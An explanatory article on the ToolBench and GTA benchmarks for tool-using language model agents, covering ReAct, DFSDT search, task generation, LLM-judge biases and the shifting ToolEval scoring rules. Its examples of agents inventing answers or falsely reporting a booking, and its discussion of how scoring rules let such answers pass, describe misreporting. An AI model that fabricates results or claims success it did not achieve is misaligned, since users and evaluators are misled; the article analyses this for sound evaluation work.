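# The GTA and ToolBench benchmarks for tool-using language model agents

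## What a tool-using agent does and what a benchmark must score

ToolBench and GTA are benchmarks (sets of tasks with rules for scoring them) for language models that use tools. A language model by itself only produces text. Developers connect it to tools, which are ordinary programs such as a calculator, a search engine or a weather service, and the model uses a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. A model that works through a task this way is called an agent. Both benchmarks test whether an agent can complete a user's task when it requires several tool requests.

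Researchers at Tsinghua University and partner institutions released ToolBench in mid-2023, and *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes it in full. ChatGPT wrote the benchmark's tasks based on 16,464 web services and also grades the agents that attempt them.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Laboratory built the GTA (General Tool Agents) benchmark. It has 229 human-written tasks about real images, 14 executable tools, and a recorded sequence of correct steps for each task.

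Other projects use the same names. *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2023), from the company SambaNova, introduced a different ToolBench in May 2023, shortly before the Tsinghua release. It covers eight tools, from Google Sheets to robot control. Two other systems are called GTA. One, by Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), generates browsing tasks on more than 50 websites. The other, the "Graph Theory Agent" of Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), solves graph problems in words, without running code. From here on, ToolBench means the benchmark of Qin and colleagues, and GTA means that of Wang and colleagues, unless noted otherwise.

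### One request, step by step

In one of GTA's sample tasks, a user supplies a picture of a receipt and asks how much they spent on food in total. The model receives the question and a short description of each tool. OCR (optical character recognition) takes an image and returns the text on it. Calculator takes an expression made of numbers and operation symbols and returns the result.

The model begins by writing a tool call, which consists of a tool name (here OCR) and arguments (here the image file). Then it stops. The harness, which is the software around the model, finds the call in the model's output, runs the OCR program and adds the result, a list of goods and prices, to the model's input. No tool identifies which goods are food, so the model must work that out itself. It then writes a call to Calculator to add the food prices. The harness runs this call too, and the model reads the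 result and writes its final answer, 10.81. Everything from the user's question to that answer, including both calls and both results, is one episode. The record of an episode is also called a transcript, trace or trajectory, according to an engineering guide from Anthropic.

Many tools run on somebody else's server, and a program requests data or actions from them through an API (application programming interface). ToolBench consists of such APIs. One of them, Search By Title, finds films and series. Its documentation lists title and country as required parameters and show type and output language as optional ones, and includes a sample response about Batman. An agent that has never used this API has little other information about how it works, and if the server is down, the agent learns this only from the error message.

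Qin and colleagues write the loop compactly. In round *t* the model produces an action *a*ₜ on the basis of

{*a*₁, *r*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁} and the instruction,

where each *r* is the real response to the action before it. Two things follow from this. A mistake in an early round remains part of the input to every later one. And because the responses come from outside, the same model with the same instruction can meet a different episode next month, if a web service has changed in the meantime.

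In these benchmarks, "multi-turn" or "multi-round" means several rounds between the model and its tools after a single request. In chatbot research, "multi-turn" usually means a long conversation with a user. In a typical item from MT-bench, a chatbot test, the user requests a travel post about Hawaii and then a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) calls the exchange with tools "multi-step" and reserves "multi-turn" for the exchange with a user. In GTA the user speaks once, and a model that answers with a question has failed. Of 62 GPT-4 errors that Wang and colleagues sorted by type, 24 were requests for more information from the user, although the query and the images already contained enough.

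In a simpler arrangement, the model writes all its calls at once and sees no results until the end. Xu and colleagues call this single-step and use it for several tools in the SambaNova benchmark. The model could not answer the receipt question this way, because the sum depends on prices it has not yet seen.

### ReAct

ToolBench and GTA both use ReAct, a prompting format introduced by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). Before each call, the model writes a thought in plain language, for instance that it should now pick out the food items. It then makes the call, and the harness returns the tool's result, called an observation. Formally, ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought is an action in *L*. It doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation, but it stays in the context and so can influence the next call.

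The original ReAct experiments gave a Google model, PaLM-540B, three actions on Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on two or more passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% for calls without thoughts and 29.4% for thoughts without calls. On the fact-checking set Fever, the figures were 60.9%, 58.9% and 56.3%. These differences are modest, but the methods failed in different ways. When Yao and colleagues read samples of the HotpotQA episodes, they found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of thoughts alone and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thought and call over and over, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures. Qin and colleagues found similar loops in ToolBench and addressed them with DFSDT, a depth-first search that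 lets the model abandon a failing sequence of calls and try another.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts deserve the credit. It traces ReAct's success in sequential decision-making tasks, such as the household text game AlfWorld, to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task. Even substituting synonyms in those examples could disrupt the results. This criticism does not apply directly to ToolBench or GTA, because the agent prompts that Qin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues print contain instructions and a format but no worked examples. It is still a good reason to treat any score as a measure of the model together with its prompt and harness.

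### What there is to grade

A benchmark must turn the record of a completed episode into a score. It can grade individual calls, the final answer, or the whole episode.

Single calls are the easiest to check by program. Xu and colleagues give the example of a robot that should move to position (20, 30), for which the correct call is `robot.move_to(20, 30)`. A model can choose the wrong function and raise the robot's arm, choose the right function but swap the coordinates, or surround the call with friendly explanation so that the harness can't execute it. Comparing the output with a reference call catches all of these errors and shows where the agent went wrong. GTA has a mode that checks single steps this way without running any tools. The model receives the first *n* steps of a reference tool chain, the human-recorded sequence of correct calls and results, and must predict step *n* + 1.

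A call can differ from the reference without being a mistake. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025), which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that exact matching of a whole sequence fails any agent that explores a little before it acts, and that human graders often give higher scores than exact matching does. One looser rule uses the longest common subsequence of the agent's sequence and the reference, which allows extra steps. Another requires only that the episode pass through certain critical states.

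A benchmark that grades only the final answer does not have to judge the route an agent took. In the receipt example, the only correct answer is 10.81. But an agent can reach a right answer through unsound work. In the hand-read HotpotQA sample, 14% of the correct answers from thoughts alone rested on invented reasoning or facts, as did 6% of ReAct's. The check also marked some right answers wrong, as 29% of ReAct's supposed failures were correct but worded differently from the label. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) adds that two agents with the same answer receive the same mark, however differently they worked.

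Some requests call for an action rather than an answer. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation, so the grader should check the database. For most of its tools, the SambaNova ToolBench similarly executes the model's calls and assesses the outcome, so the calls need not match the reference. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) objects that such a check ignores how the agent reached the final state. The check is also difficult in ToolBench because the people running the benchmark don't control the systems behind its thousands of third-party web services.

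The remaining option is to grade the whole episode, which someone has to read. People are slow and expensive, so benchmarks increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's episode. A typical prompt, from *AJ-Bench* (2026), contains the task instruction and the full trajectory, along with directions to be impartial, look for errors, and give an explanation followed by a verdict of true or false.

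### How far to trust an LLM judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early study of LLM judges. It distinguishes pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, from single-answer grading, in which the judge scores one answer. Either method can include a reference solution. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another. This result made LLM judges respectable, but it concerns chat answers. In a tool-use episode, the judge must also decide whether the data the tools returned were valid and whether the agent used them properly.

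The same study found serious faults in the models' judgments. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The researchers also took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. The experiment most relevant to tool use involved mathematics questions. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments, sometimes on problems it could solve by itself, because the answers it was shown misled it. With a reference solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

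These judges are old, but newer ones have similar faults. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that models that judge images as well as text are still sensitive to order and tend to favour long answers and their own output. The direction of a bias can also differ between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judge models preferred the longer version of an answer, Claude tended to prefer the shorter, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Changing the judge can therefore change a score even when the agent stays the same. Some benchmarks, such as *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, run the judge several times and take a majority vote, which reduces random variation in the verdicts but does not correct a consistent bias.

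### Many correct paths

Even a perfectly consistent judge would need to know what counts as correct, and for tool use this is often unclear. An agent with the receipt could correctly add the food prices in one call or several, or subtract everything else from the total. An example from Qin and colleagues is much more open-ended. A user wants a birthday surprise for a friend whose favourite actress is Hailee Steinfeld. The agent finds that she appeared in a recent Spider-Man film and suggests a Spider-Woman mask. Another agent might call a different API and suggest cinema tickets, and it is hard to see why that would be worse. In another branch of the same example, the API returns a message that its server is not available. Giving up may then be the most honest thing an agent can do, and the grader needs a rule for that too.

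Qin and colleagues concluded that specifying a fixed correct path for each ToolBench task was not feasible, because the possible paths are potentially infinite and the APIs change over time. Human experts also often disagreed about which of two episodes was better. One might prefer a quick answer from a few APIs, while another might prefer an agent that tried them all to cross-check its information. *Beyond the Final Answer* describes the same problem for agents in general: grading against a single reference path makes the assessment less accurate, but annotating every path costs too much.

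ToolBench lets the agent use any sequence of tool calls and has an LLM judge score the episode using written rules, so its scores depend on the judge and on which web services were working that day. GTA's annotators instead wrote most questions to have one definite answer, and they recorded one reference tool chain for every question. This makes the answers far easier to check but leaves out most requests like the birthday surprise.

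## The 2023 ToolBench tasks, built from 16,464 web APIs

Qin and colleagues built ToolBench mainly as training data. In 2023, openly available models such as Meta's LLaMA were much worse at using tools than ChatGPT, and the team wanted a large set of worked examples for such models to learn from. Earlier datasets covered few real APIs, mostly contained requests for a single tool, and in some cases never ran the calls. The team trained a small LLaMA model, called ToolLLaMA, on ToolBench. The 1,100 test tasks came from the same process as the training examples. ChatGPT carried out most of that process, which explains many of the tasks' oddities.

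### The crawl of RapidAPI

RapidAPI is an online marketplace where developers list their APIs and can charge for them. A customer registers once and receives a key that works across the whole site. The site sorts tools into 49 categories, such as sports and finance, and each tool consists of one or more APIs. A weather tool might have one API for today's forecast and another for past rainfall. The site also groups tools into more than 500 narrower collections, such as database APIs, whose members can come from different categories.

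Qin and colleagues first gathered 10,853 tools containing 53,190 APIs. For each API they saved the name, description, parameters, sample code and an example response. Many of the APIs did not work, so the team called each one and discarded those that failed. They then checked the responses and dropped APIs that were consistently slow or that returned error messages or a web page's source code. This left 3,451 tools and 16,464 APIs, just under a third of the original collection.

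The filter showed only that an API worked in 2023. Owners could still change their APIs, charge for them or shut them down, and many of the APIs later failed. Users needed their own RapidAPI key and had to subscribe to APIs individually. In August 2023 the team opened a server that handled both for approved users, according to a copy of the project's documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms. Nokia has since bought Rapid's technology, including its API marketplace, according to Wooden (2024) in *Nokia reinforces its API push with purchase of Rapid*.

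### Requests written to fit the APIs

Qin and colleagues sampled APIs from the catalogue first and then had ChatGPT invent requests to fit them, rather than starting with things people wanted done. They said they did this because it let them cover every API and most combinations, and produce many tasks that need several tools together.

In each round, the team sampled a set of APIs, *S* = {API₁, …, APIₙ}. ChatGPT received the documentation of every API in *S*, along with three randomly chosen example requests. Human experts had written the examples, 12 for single-tool requests and 36 for multi-tool requests. ChatGPT returned pairs (*q*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ), where *q*ᵢ is an instruction and *R*ᵢ ⊂ *S* is the list of APIs it listed as relevant to that instruction. The team deleted any pair that included an API from outside *S*.

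The prompt's instructions were to write ten requests at a time. Seven had to be very specific, and the other three had to be long and describe a complicated situation. Every request had to be at least thirty words long and need two to five APIs. Some had to be polite and others blunt, and the subjects had to include the user, friends, family and company.

The team sampled APIs in three ways, which give the three types of instruction:

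- **I1, single-tool.** The team went through the tools one by one and had ChatGPT write instructions for the APIs of each. This produced 87,413 instructions. They usually still need several calls, because the prompt ruled out requests that use only one API.
- **I2, same category.** The team picked two to five tools from one RapidAPI category and took at most three APIs from each, which produced 84,815 instructions.
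- **I3, same collection.** The procedure was the same, but the tools came from one collection. This produced 25,251 instructions.

The team restricted combinations to tools from one category or collection because, when it combined tools at random from the whole catalogue, they were often too unrelated for any natural request to cover them all. The released data files and some later papers call the same three types G1, G2 and G3.

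### The six test groups

Qin and colleagues used held-out instructions to test whether ToolLLaMA had learned to use tools in general or only those in its training data. The test has three levels. At the first, the instructions are new but the tools appeared in training. At the second, the tools are also new but belong to a category that appeared in training. At the third, the category is new as well.

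| Test group | Tools needed | What is new compared with the training data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1-Inst. | One tool | The instruction | 200 |
| I1-Tool | One tool | The tool | 200 |
| I1-Cat. | One tool | The tool and its category | 200 |
| I2-Inst. | Several from one category | The instruction | 200 |
| I2-Cat. | Several from one category | The tools and their category | 200 |
| I3-Inst. | Several from one collection | The instruction | 100 |

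The benchmark omits the other three combinations. I2 has no middle level because the team thought that training on different tools from the same category had already made it redundant. I3 has only the first level because its collections already mix tools from different categories. The task counts come from *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a later revision of the benchmark. An early version of the project's documentation, OpenBMB's *tool LLM*, lists only 100 tasks for every group, so scores from the first weeks may come from a smaller test.

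The label "unseen" applies only to models trained on ToolBench. ChatGPT had no such training, so I1-Tool tasks are no newer to it than I1-Inst. tasks. Yet ChatGPT with DFSDT passed 54.5% of I1-Inst. and 65.0% of I1-Tool, so the groups evidently differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to training. ToolLLaMA passed 57.0% and 61.0%, respectively. Its results on new tools are encouraging, but comparing its scores across groups does not cleanly measure generalisation.

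Researchers still use these divisions. *DeepAgent* (2025) takes its ToolBench tasks only from I3, while *ToolOmni* (2026) describes all three types as a test of how well an agent generalises.

### One episode

The documentation of all 16,464 APIs would not fit into the model's input, so a subset has to be chosen before each episode starts. In the standard test, the harness supplies the oracle APIs, which are the whole sample *S* from which ChatGPT wrote the instruction, including any APIs it did not mark as relevant. An I2 or I3 task therefore comes with at most 15 APIs. Qin and colleagues compare this to a user who specifies which services to use. Supplying so few APIs also removes much of the difficulty of having thousands of them.

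The harness presents each API to the model as a function it can call. In the birthday example from the previous section, the model first called the API `get_extra_character_details` with the name "Hailee Steinfeld", and the response included her age and recent films.

Real APIs often return far more text than this, and the models of 2023 had short inputs. LLaMA-2 accepted 4,096 tokens (pieces of words), so the team extended this to 8,192 for ToolLLaMA and limited each API response to 1,024. They used ChatGPT to identify unimportant fields in advance from one example response per API. When a response exceeds the limit, the harness removes those fields, and if the rest is still too long, it keeps only the first 1,024 tokens. Human evaluators found that the important information survived, but a fact near the end of a long list can still be lost before the response reaches the model. The published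 commands for ToolLLaMA set the compression method to "truncate", which suggests that people who ran them got truncation without the field removal.

An episode ends when the model calls a special function, Finish. The model can use it to give a final answer, which is the only part a user would see, or to give up because it cannot complete the task with the APIs it has. Under the pass-rate rules, some justified refusals do not count as failures.

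### Retrieved APIs

To make the setting more realistic, Qin and colleagues trained a retriever to pick the APIs, using a small neural network based on BERT, an older language model from Google. The retriever turns the instruction and each API's documentation into vectors, then ranks the APIs by how similar their vectors are to the instruction's. The team trained it with ChatGPT's lists of relevant APIs as positive examples and other APIs as negative examples.

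They measured the ranking with NDCG, a score that reaches 100 when all the relevant items are at the top. Over the first five results, the retriever averaged 84.9, an OpenAI embedding model 45.4, and BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, 17.0. These scores probably overstate how well the retriever would work for real users, because ChatGPT had the API documentation when it wrote the instructions. A real user would not know how RapidAPI's developers had described their services.

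When ToolLLaMA received the retriever's top five APIs instead of the oracle set, its average pass rate rose slightly, from 66.7% to 67.3%. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the catalogue's many near-duplicates, among which the retriever sometimes found a better API than the original. That may be true, but the scoring could also explain the rise, because an agent could pass a task that the judge considered impossible with the retrieved APIs. *AnyTool* (Du, Wei and Zhang, 2024) removed unsolvable tasks and counted only solved ones as passes. ToolLLaMA then averaged slightly higher with the oracle APIs (25.6%) than with the retriever (22.9%), as one would expect.

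### DFSDT, step by step

A ReAct agent can fall into loops, and it explores only one of many possible routes. In pilot studies by Qin and colleagues, even GPT-4 often failed to find a valid solution. The team needed successful episodes as training examples, so every failure wasted money.

DFSDT (depth-first search-based decision tree) starts like ReAct, and each step becomes a node in a tree. If the first sequence of calls leads to a final answer, the search stops. If the model gives up, the harness abandons that branch and returns to an earlier point. It shows the model its previous attempts from there and tells it to try something different from all of them. The new call starts another branch, and this repeats until the model finds an answer or the budget runs out.

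DFSDT searches depth-first because a training example needs only one valid path, and a breadth-first search would use requests to extend many branches at once. A textbook depth-first search would generate several candidate calls at every step, rank them and follow the best. Ranking *n* candidates by having a language model compare two at a time takes on the order of *n* log *n* requests. The team found that the first candidate usually ranked highest, so they skipped the ranking and generated alternatives only after a failure. If the model never gives up on a branch, DFSDT makes no more requests than ReAct.

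Returning to an earlier point restores the text of the episode but does not undo changes that API calls made on external servers. This hardly matters for a film search. But if the abandoned branch had created an account or sent a message, the agent would continue with no record of having done so.

DFSDT's search uses more model calls than a single ReAct attempt, so comparing the two directly would be unfair. Qin and colleagues therefore added a baseline, ReAct@N, which repeats ReAct until its total cost matches that of DFSDT and passes if any attempt finds a valid solution. All three methods used ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage of instructions passed.

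| Type of instruction | ReAct | ReAct@N | DFSDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 (single tool) | 37.8 | 49.4 | 58.0 |
| I2 (same category) | 40.6 | 49.4 | 70.6 |
| I3 (same collection) | 27.6 | 34.6 | 62.8 |
| Average | 35.3 | 44.5 | 63.8 |

DFSDT beats ReAct by 28.5 points on average. Repeating ReAct accounts for 9.2 of those points, so about a third of the gain comes from using more compute. The remaining advantage is much larger on multi-tool tasks (28.2 points for I3) than on single-tool tasks (8.6 for I1). This makes sense, because restarting a long episode discards more good steps. But DFSDT also gives the model a record of what has already failed, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the benefit of keeping good steps. Some of the gain could also come from the pass-rate rules, because an agent that searches tries more APIs, and the rules count giving up as a pass if the agent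 has tried all of them without success.

Guo and colleagues later used only tasks they had judged solvable and scored whether the answer solved them. Search with DFSDT still raised average scores, though less for the stronger models. One version of GPT-3.5 rose from 46.6% to 63.0%, GPT-4 from 48.2% to 58.5%, and the newer GPT-4 Turbo from 53.1% to 60.6%.

### The solution paths kept for training

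Qin and colleagues ran ChatGPT with DFSDT on all of the nearly 200,000 instructions and dropped the roughly one third that it did not complete. This left 126,486 pairs of an instruction and a solution path, from 469,585 real API calls.

A path that passed could still be a poor training example. In *Quality Matters* (2024), Iskander, Cohen and colleagues used ChatGPT to look for errors in about 125,000 of the training examples. It flagged wrong, missing or invented parameter values in 47.9% of them and unnecessary calls in 45.1%. It flagged at least one fault of any kind, in the instruction or the calls, in 84.0%. ChatGPT and human annotators agreed on whether an example was entirely correct for 43 of 50 examples.

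The errors also affected the models trained on the data. Iskander and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 examples that passed their filters, and it solved 54% of a cleaned-up test set. The same model solved 45% when trained on the 73,000 examples used to train the published ToolLLaMA, and 35% when trained on 10,000 random examples.

### Weaknesses in the requests

ChatGPT had to find a use for whatever APIs it received, so many requests combine things that nobody would ask for together. The prompt encouraged this. In its model answer for a basketball news tool, a cat facts tool and a hotel tool, a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and needs a hotel for the party. One of the human-written examples asks for cricket articles and chemical elements for a paper on exercise. Qin and colleagues reported that human evaluation had found the instructions highly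 diverse and representative of practical situations. The instructions are diverse, but some don't resemble practical requests. For example, Iskander and colleagues found one that asks for the details of all NBA players and then for a random Chuck Norris joke.

Other requests largely spell out their own solution. The prompt told ChatGPT not to name the APIs to use, but the examples supplied with it came close to naming them. One example, for a tool that draws pictures out of text characters, includes the sentence "You can first retrieve available figlet styles and then generate ASCII art". Figlet is the name of one of the APIs. An agent given such a request hardly has to plan, because the request already lists the calls in order. Another generated instruction asks for films in the genre with "genreId '80'", as a programmer would fill in a parameter, although a person would more likely ask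 for a genre by name, such as crime or comedy.

Some APIs require parameters such as an address, and in these benchmarks the agent has no user to ask for them. Qin and colleagues therefore told ChatGPT to "generate random information for required parameters", including exact road and district names, and to invent companies where necessary. This supplies the missing values, but the APIs run on real servers, which may have no record of an invented address or product number. Qin and colleagues note that an invalid email address, for example, can make an instruction unsolvable. ChatGPT also often did not follow this instruction, and wrote requests about "a famous actor" or "a specific template I have in mind" without saying which.

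Iskander and colleagues had five annotators check 674 of the 1,100 test tasks by hand. They found that 27.6% lacked necessary details, 21.5% joined unrelated requests, and 32.7% were impossible with the APIs supplied. A task can have more than one of these faults. In one impossible task from the dataset, the user wants to create a temporary email address, but the APIs can only list domains and fetch a message. The annotators repaired what they could and discarded 37.7% of the tasks, which left 420. The percentages are approximate because the annotators had agreed only moderately about coherence and solvability in a trial on 20 training examples. Still, if about a third of the tasks have no solution, the benchmark needs a rule for what an agent should do with them.

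Finally, the test tasks have no fixed correct answer. The team therefore didn't have to annotate 1,100 tasks by hand, but the benchmark became harder to reuse. *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024) required a list of the correct tools for 400 of the I1 tasks. The only reference available was a GPT-3.5 episode for each task, and these episodes included irrelevant tools, so three experts had to pick out the correct ones by hand. Without a stored answer, a comparison between two agents also depends on both having used the same APIs. The preprint by Qin and colleagues states that anyone who compares models must use the same version of the APIs for all of them.

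## How ToolBench's 2023 evaluator scores an episode

ToolBench stores no correct answers, so Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the episodes. They modelled their evaluator, ToolEval, on AlpacaEval, an automatic evaluator for chat models. ToolEval's pass rate is the percentage of test instructions that an agent completes within a limited budget. Its win rate is the percentage of instructions on which ChatGPT prefers the agent's episode to a fixed baseline agent's.

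The pass rate is harder to interpret than this definition suggests. Its rules changed between the first preprint and the published paper, and under the revised rules an episode can pass even if the user got nothing. The evaluator that people ran also seems to have used simpler rules than those in the paper.

### Two versions in 2023

In the July 2023 preprint, an episode passed if the agent called Finish with a final answer within 200 actions. Qin and colleagues added rules to exclude final answers that only apologised and declined. This test is easy to run and almost mechanical, but it checks only that the agent delivered an answer. An invented answer can therefore pass, and an agent that correctly reports that every server is down fails.

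On 29 September 2023 the project announced a new version of ToolEval that it said was more stable and covered more models, including GPT-4, according to the copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The 2024 conference paper contains the new rules and the results obtained with them. The September 2023 version is probably the final one, since the documentation's news list, copied in March 2025, includes no later version, and the project's code was last changed on 21 May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*.

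The score's name stayed the same when its definition was revised, so readers have to check which definition a study used. For example, *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the July definition for its main results and puts the revised one in an appendix.

### The revised pass rules

Under the revised rules, ChatGPT first decides whether the instruction is solvable. An instruction is solvable if, for example, at least one of the supplied tools could help, and unsolvable if all the APIs are irrelevant or it contains invalid information. ChatGPT then considers whether the agent gave a final answer or gave up, and labels the episode Pass, Fail or Unsure.

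| Instruction | Ending | Circumstances | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Final answer | It completely resolves the instruction | Pass |
| Solvable | Final answer | It is incomplete or a refusal, although the tools returned valid information | Fail |
| Solvable | Final answer | It is a refusal or resolves nothing, but the agent tried all the APIs and none returned valid information | Pass |
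| Solvable | Final answer | The judge cannot tell whether it resolves the instruction | Unsure |
| Solvable | Giving up | The agent tried all the APIs extensively and received nothing helpful | Pass |
| Solvable | Giving up | The agent called only a few APIs, or received valid information | Fail |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | It resolves the instruction after all | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | It is a refusal | Pass |
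| Unsolvable | Final answer | It is invented and falsely reports success | Fail |
| Unsolvable | Giving up | Any | Pass |

ChatGPT judges each episode at least four times, and a majority vote decides the label. Four votes can tie, and Qin and colleagues give no rule for breaking ties. The sample commands in the documentation use seven judgements.

In four of the six rows that end in a Pass, the user receives no solution. These rows are reasonable because an agent can't repair somebody else's server, and a benchmark that failed every refusal would encourage agents to make things up. But they also mean that the pass rate doesn't measure how often users get what they asked for, and it can rise when APIs stop working. For example, an agent that receives valid data from an API but gives an incomplete answer fails. If the API later shuts down, the same agent can try everything, report that nothing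 worked, and pass. Trying every API is also easier when there are only a few, and in the retriever setting there are five.

The table has no row for an agent that uses up its budget without calling Finish, or for one that tries only one of several dead APIs and then writes a refusal as its final answer. The second case resembles giving up too early and would presumably fail. The paper also does not specify how an Unsure label counts towards the pass rate.

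### Three endings to one request

The birthday request from the first section, for a fan of Hailee Steinfeld, shows how the rules work. Suppose the agent has three APIs, and ChatGPT labels the instruction solvable because one of them provides facts about actors.

In the ending that Qin and colleagues print, the agent suggests a Spider-Woman mask. This is a Pass if the judge rates the request as completely resolved. Whether a suggestion resolves such an open request is a matter of opinion, and a judge that could not determine this would output Unsure.

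Now suppose all three servers are down. The agent tries each API, receives only error messages, and tells the user that it could not find anything. This is also a Pass, and it would still be one if the agent gave up at that point without a final answer. If the agent had given up after trying only one API, it would have failed. The judge might decide that the outage makes the instruction unsolvable, but the agent would still pass for honestly reporting that it found nothing.

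In a third ending, the servers are down again, but the agent invents an answer, writing that Steinfeld will be signing posters nearby on Saturday and that it has reserved two places. If the judge classifies the instruction as unsolvable, the rule against invented answers applies and the episode fails. The rules for solvable instructions don't mention invented answers. Under those rules, the judge would pass the episode as complete if it accepted the answer as true. If it detected the invention, it would have to conclude that the answer resolves nothing, but a literal reading of the rules would still give a Pass because the agent tried all the APIs and none returned valid information. ChatGPT might well fail the episode anyway, but that would depart from the written rules.

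### A simpler procedure in practice

Guo and colleagues describe a different procedure for computing ToolBench's pass rate. Four of them, including Qin, had also worked on the original benchmark, so they were well placed to know how the evaluator ran. By their account, a version of GPT-3.5 separately judges whether the task is solvable and whether the answer solves it. Either judgement can also be "unsure", and the two together determine the result.

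| | Answer solves the task | Answer does not solve it | Judge unsure about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task solvable | Pass | Fail | Random |
| Judge unsure about the task | Pass | Random | Random |
| Task unsolvable | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only one of the nine combinations always fails. The procedure is more lenient than the paper's rules in some cases and stricter in others. An invented answer to an unsolvable task fails under the paper's rules but passes under this procedure. An honest refusal on a solvable task passes under the paper's rules if the agent tried every API, but fails here if the judge marks the task as unsolved, no matter how many nonworking APIs the agent tried. The next table compares all three sets of rules, leaving out cases in which the judge is unsure.

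| Ending | July 2023 rule | Revised rules in the paper | Procedure described by Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Honest refusal after every API failed | Fail | Pass | Pass if the task is unsolvable, otherwise Fail |
| Invented answer after every API failed | Pass | Fail if the task is unsolvable, otherwise unclear | Pass if the task is unsolvable, otherwise depends on whether the judge believes it |

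The random results add noise unrelated to the agent. If a pass and a fail are equally likely, 20 random results in a group of 200 tasks give 10 passes on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. This alone would move the group's pass rate by about one percentage point from one evaluation to the next.

The automatic pass for unsolvable tasks probably matters more. If the judge marked tasks as unsolvable as often as Iskander and colleagues' annotators did, an agent that solved nothing would still pass about a third of the tasks. The score therefore depends heavily on the solvability judgement. That judgement should be the same for every agent, but Guo and colleagues later found that it varied between runs on the same tasks.

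### Win rate

To calculate the win rate, Qin and colleagues compare each agent's episode with one by ChatGPT using ReAct on the same instruction. A passed episode automatically beats a failed one. If both passed or both failed, ChatGPT picks a winner or declares a tie using six criteria:

- information richness, meaning whether the final answer contains everything needed to answer the instruction;
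- factuality, meaning whether it accurately describes what the agent did and what failed;
- reasoning, meaning whether it explains in detail why a request remains unresolved;
- the number of milestones the agent reached;
- exploration, where trying more of the potentially useful APIs is better;
- cost, where fewer repeated calls are better if both agents used the same number of APIs.

The paper does not define "milestone" or say how it weights the criteria. As with the pass rate, ChatGPT judges each pair at least four times and the majority decides.

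These criteria also changed after July. In the preprint, if both episodes solved the instruction, the one with fewer steps won, and answer quality mattered only if they took the same number of steps. If both failed, the judge looked for more successful API calls and more varied tool use. The revised criteria list the answer's content first and count extra exploration as an advantage. A short, adequate episode that beat a more thorough one under the July criteria could therefore lose to it under the September criteria.

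The command that computes the win rate takes the pass results as an input, according to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Errors in the pass verdicts therefore affect the win rate. If the judge wrongly passes an episode, that episode beats any failed one without the two being compared.

In the main results, each tie counts as half a win for each side. GPT-4 with DFSDT won 64.2% of its comparisons outright and tied 12.4%, which gives a reported win rate of 70.4%. An agent can therefore score above 50% without winning most of its comparisons, as ToolLLaMA with ReAct did on the I2-Inst. group, where it scored 50.8% with 45.5% outright wins.

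An agent can also win without completing the task. Claude-2 with ReAct passed only 6.8% of instructions but won 30.7% outright. A failed episode can win only against another failed episode, so at least 23.9 of those 30.7 points, or more than three quarters of the wins, came from pairs in which both agents failed. In those pairs, the judge was choosing between two failed attempts, and a candid explanation or a few more API calls could decide the result.

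A win rate is also meaningful only relative to its baseline, which later studies have changed. Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT with DFSDT, and *ToolGate* (2026) used a much newer model, Qwen-3 235B, with ReAct. Even which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the set-up. ChatGPT with DFSDT had a higher win rate than ToolLLaMA (64.3% against 60.0%) when Qin and colleagues compared each with ChatGPT using ReAct, but ToolLLaMA won 57% of the time when Chen and colleagues compared the two directly.

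### The 2023 results

The table shows the average scores that Qin and colleagues reported over the six test groups, using the revised evaluator. All the agents had the oracle APIs. The models are long out of date, but later studies often start from these figures.

| Model | Pass rate, ReAct | Pass rate, DFSDT | Win rate, ReAct | Win rate, DFSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2 | 71.1 | 64.4 | 70.4 |
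| ToolLLaMA | 29.0 | 66.7 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| ChatGPT | 40.2 | 64.8 | baseline | 64.3 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 16.5 | 43.1 | 33.2 | 46.3 |
| Claude-2 | 6.8 | 22.6 | 34.4 | 43.5 |
| Vicuna and Alpaca | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

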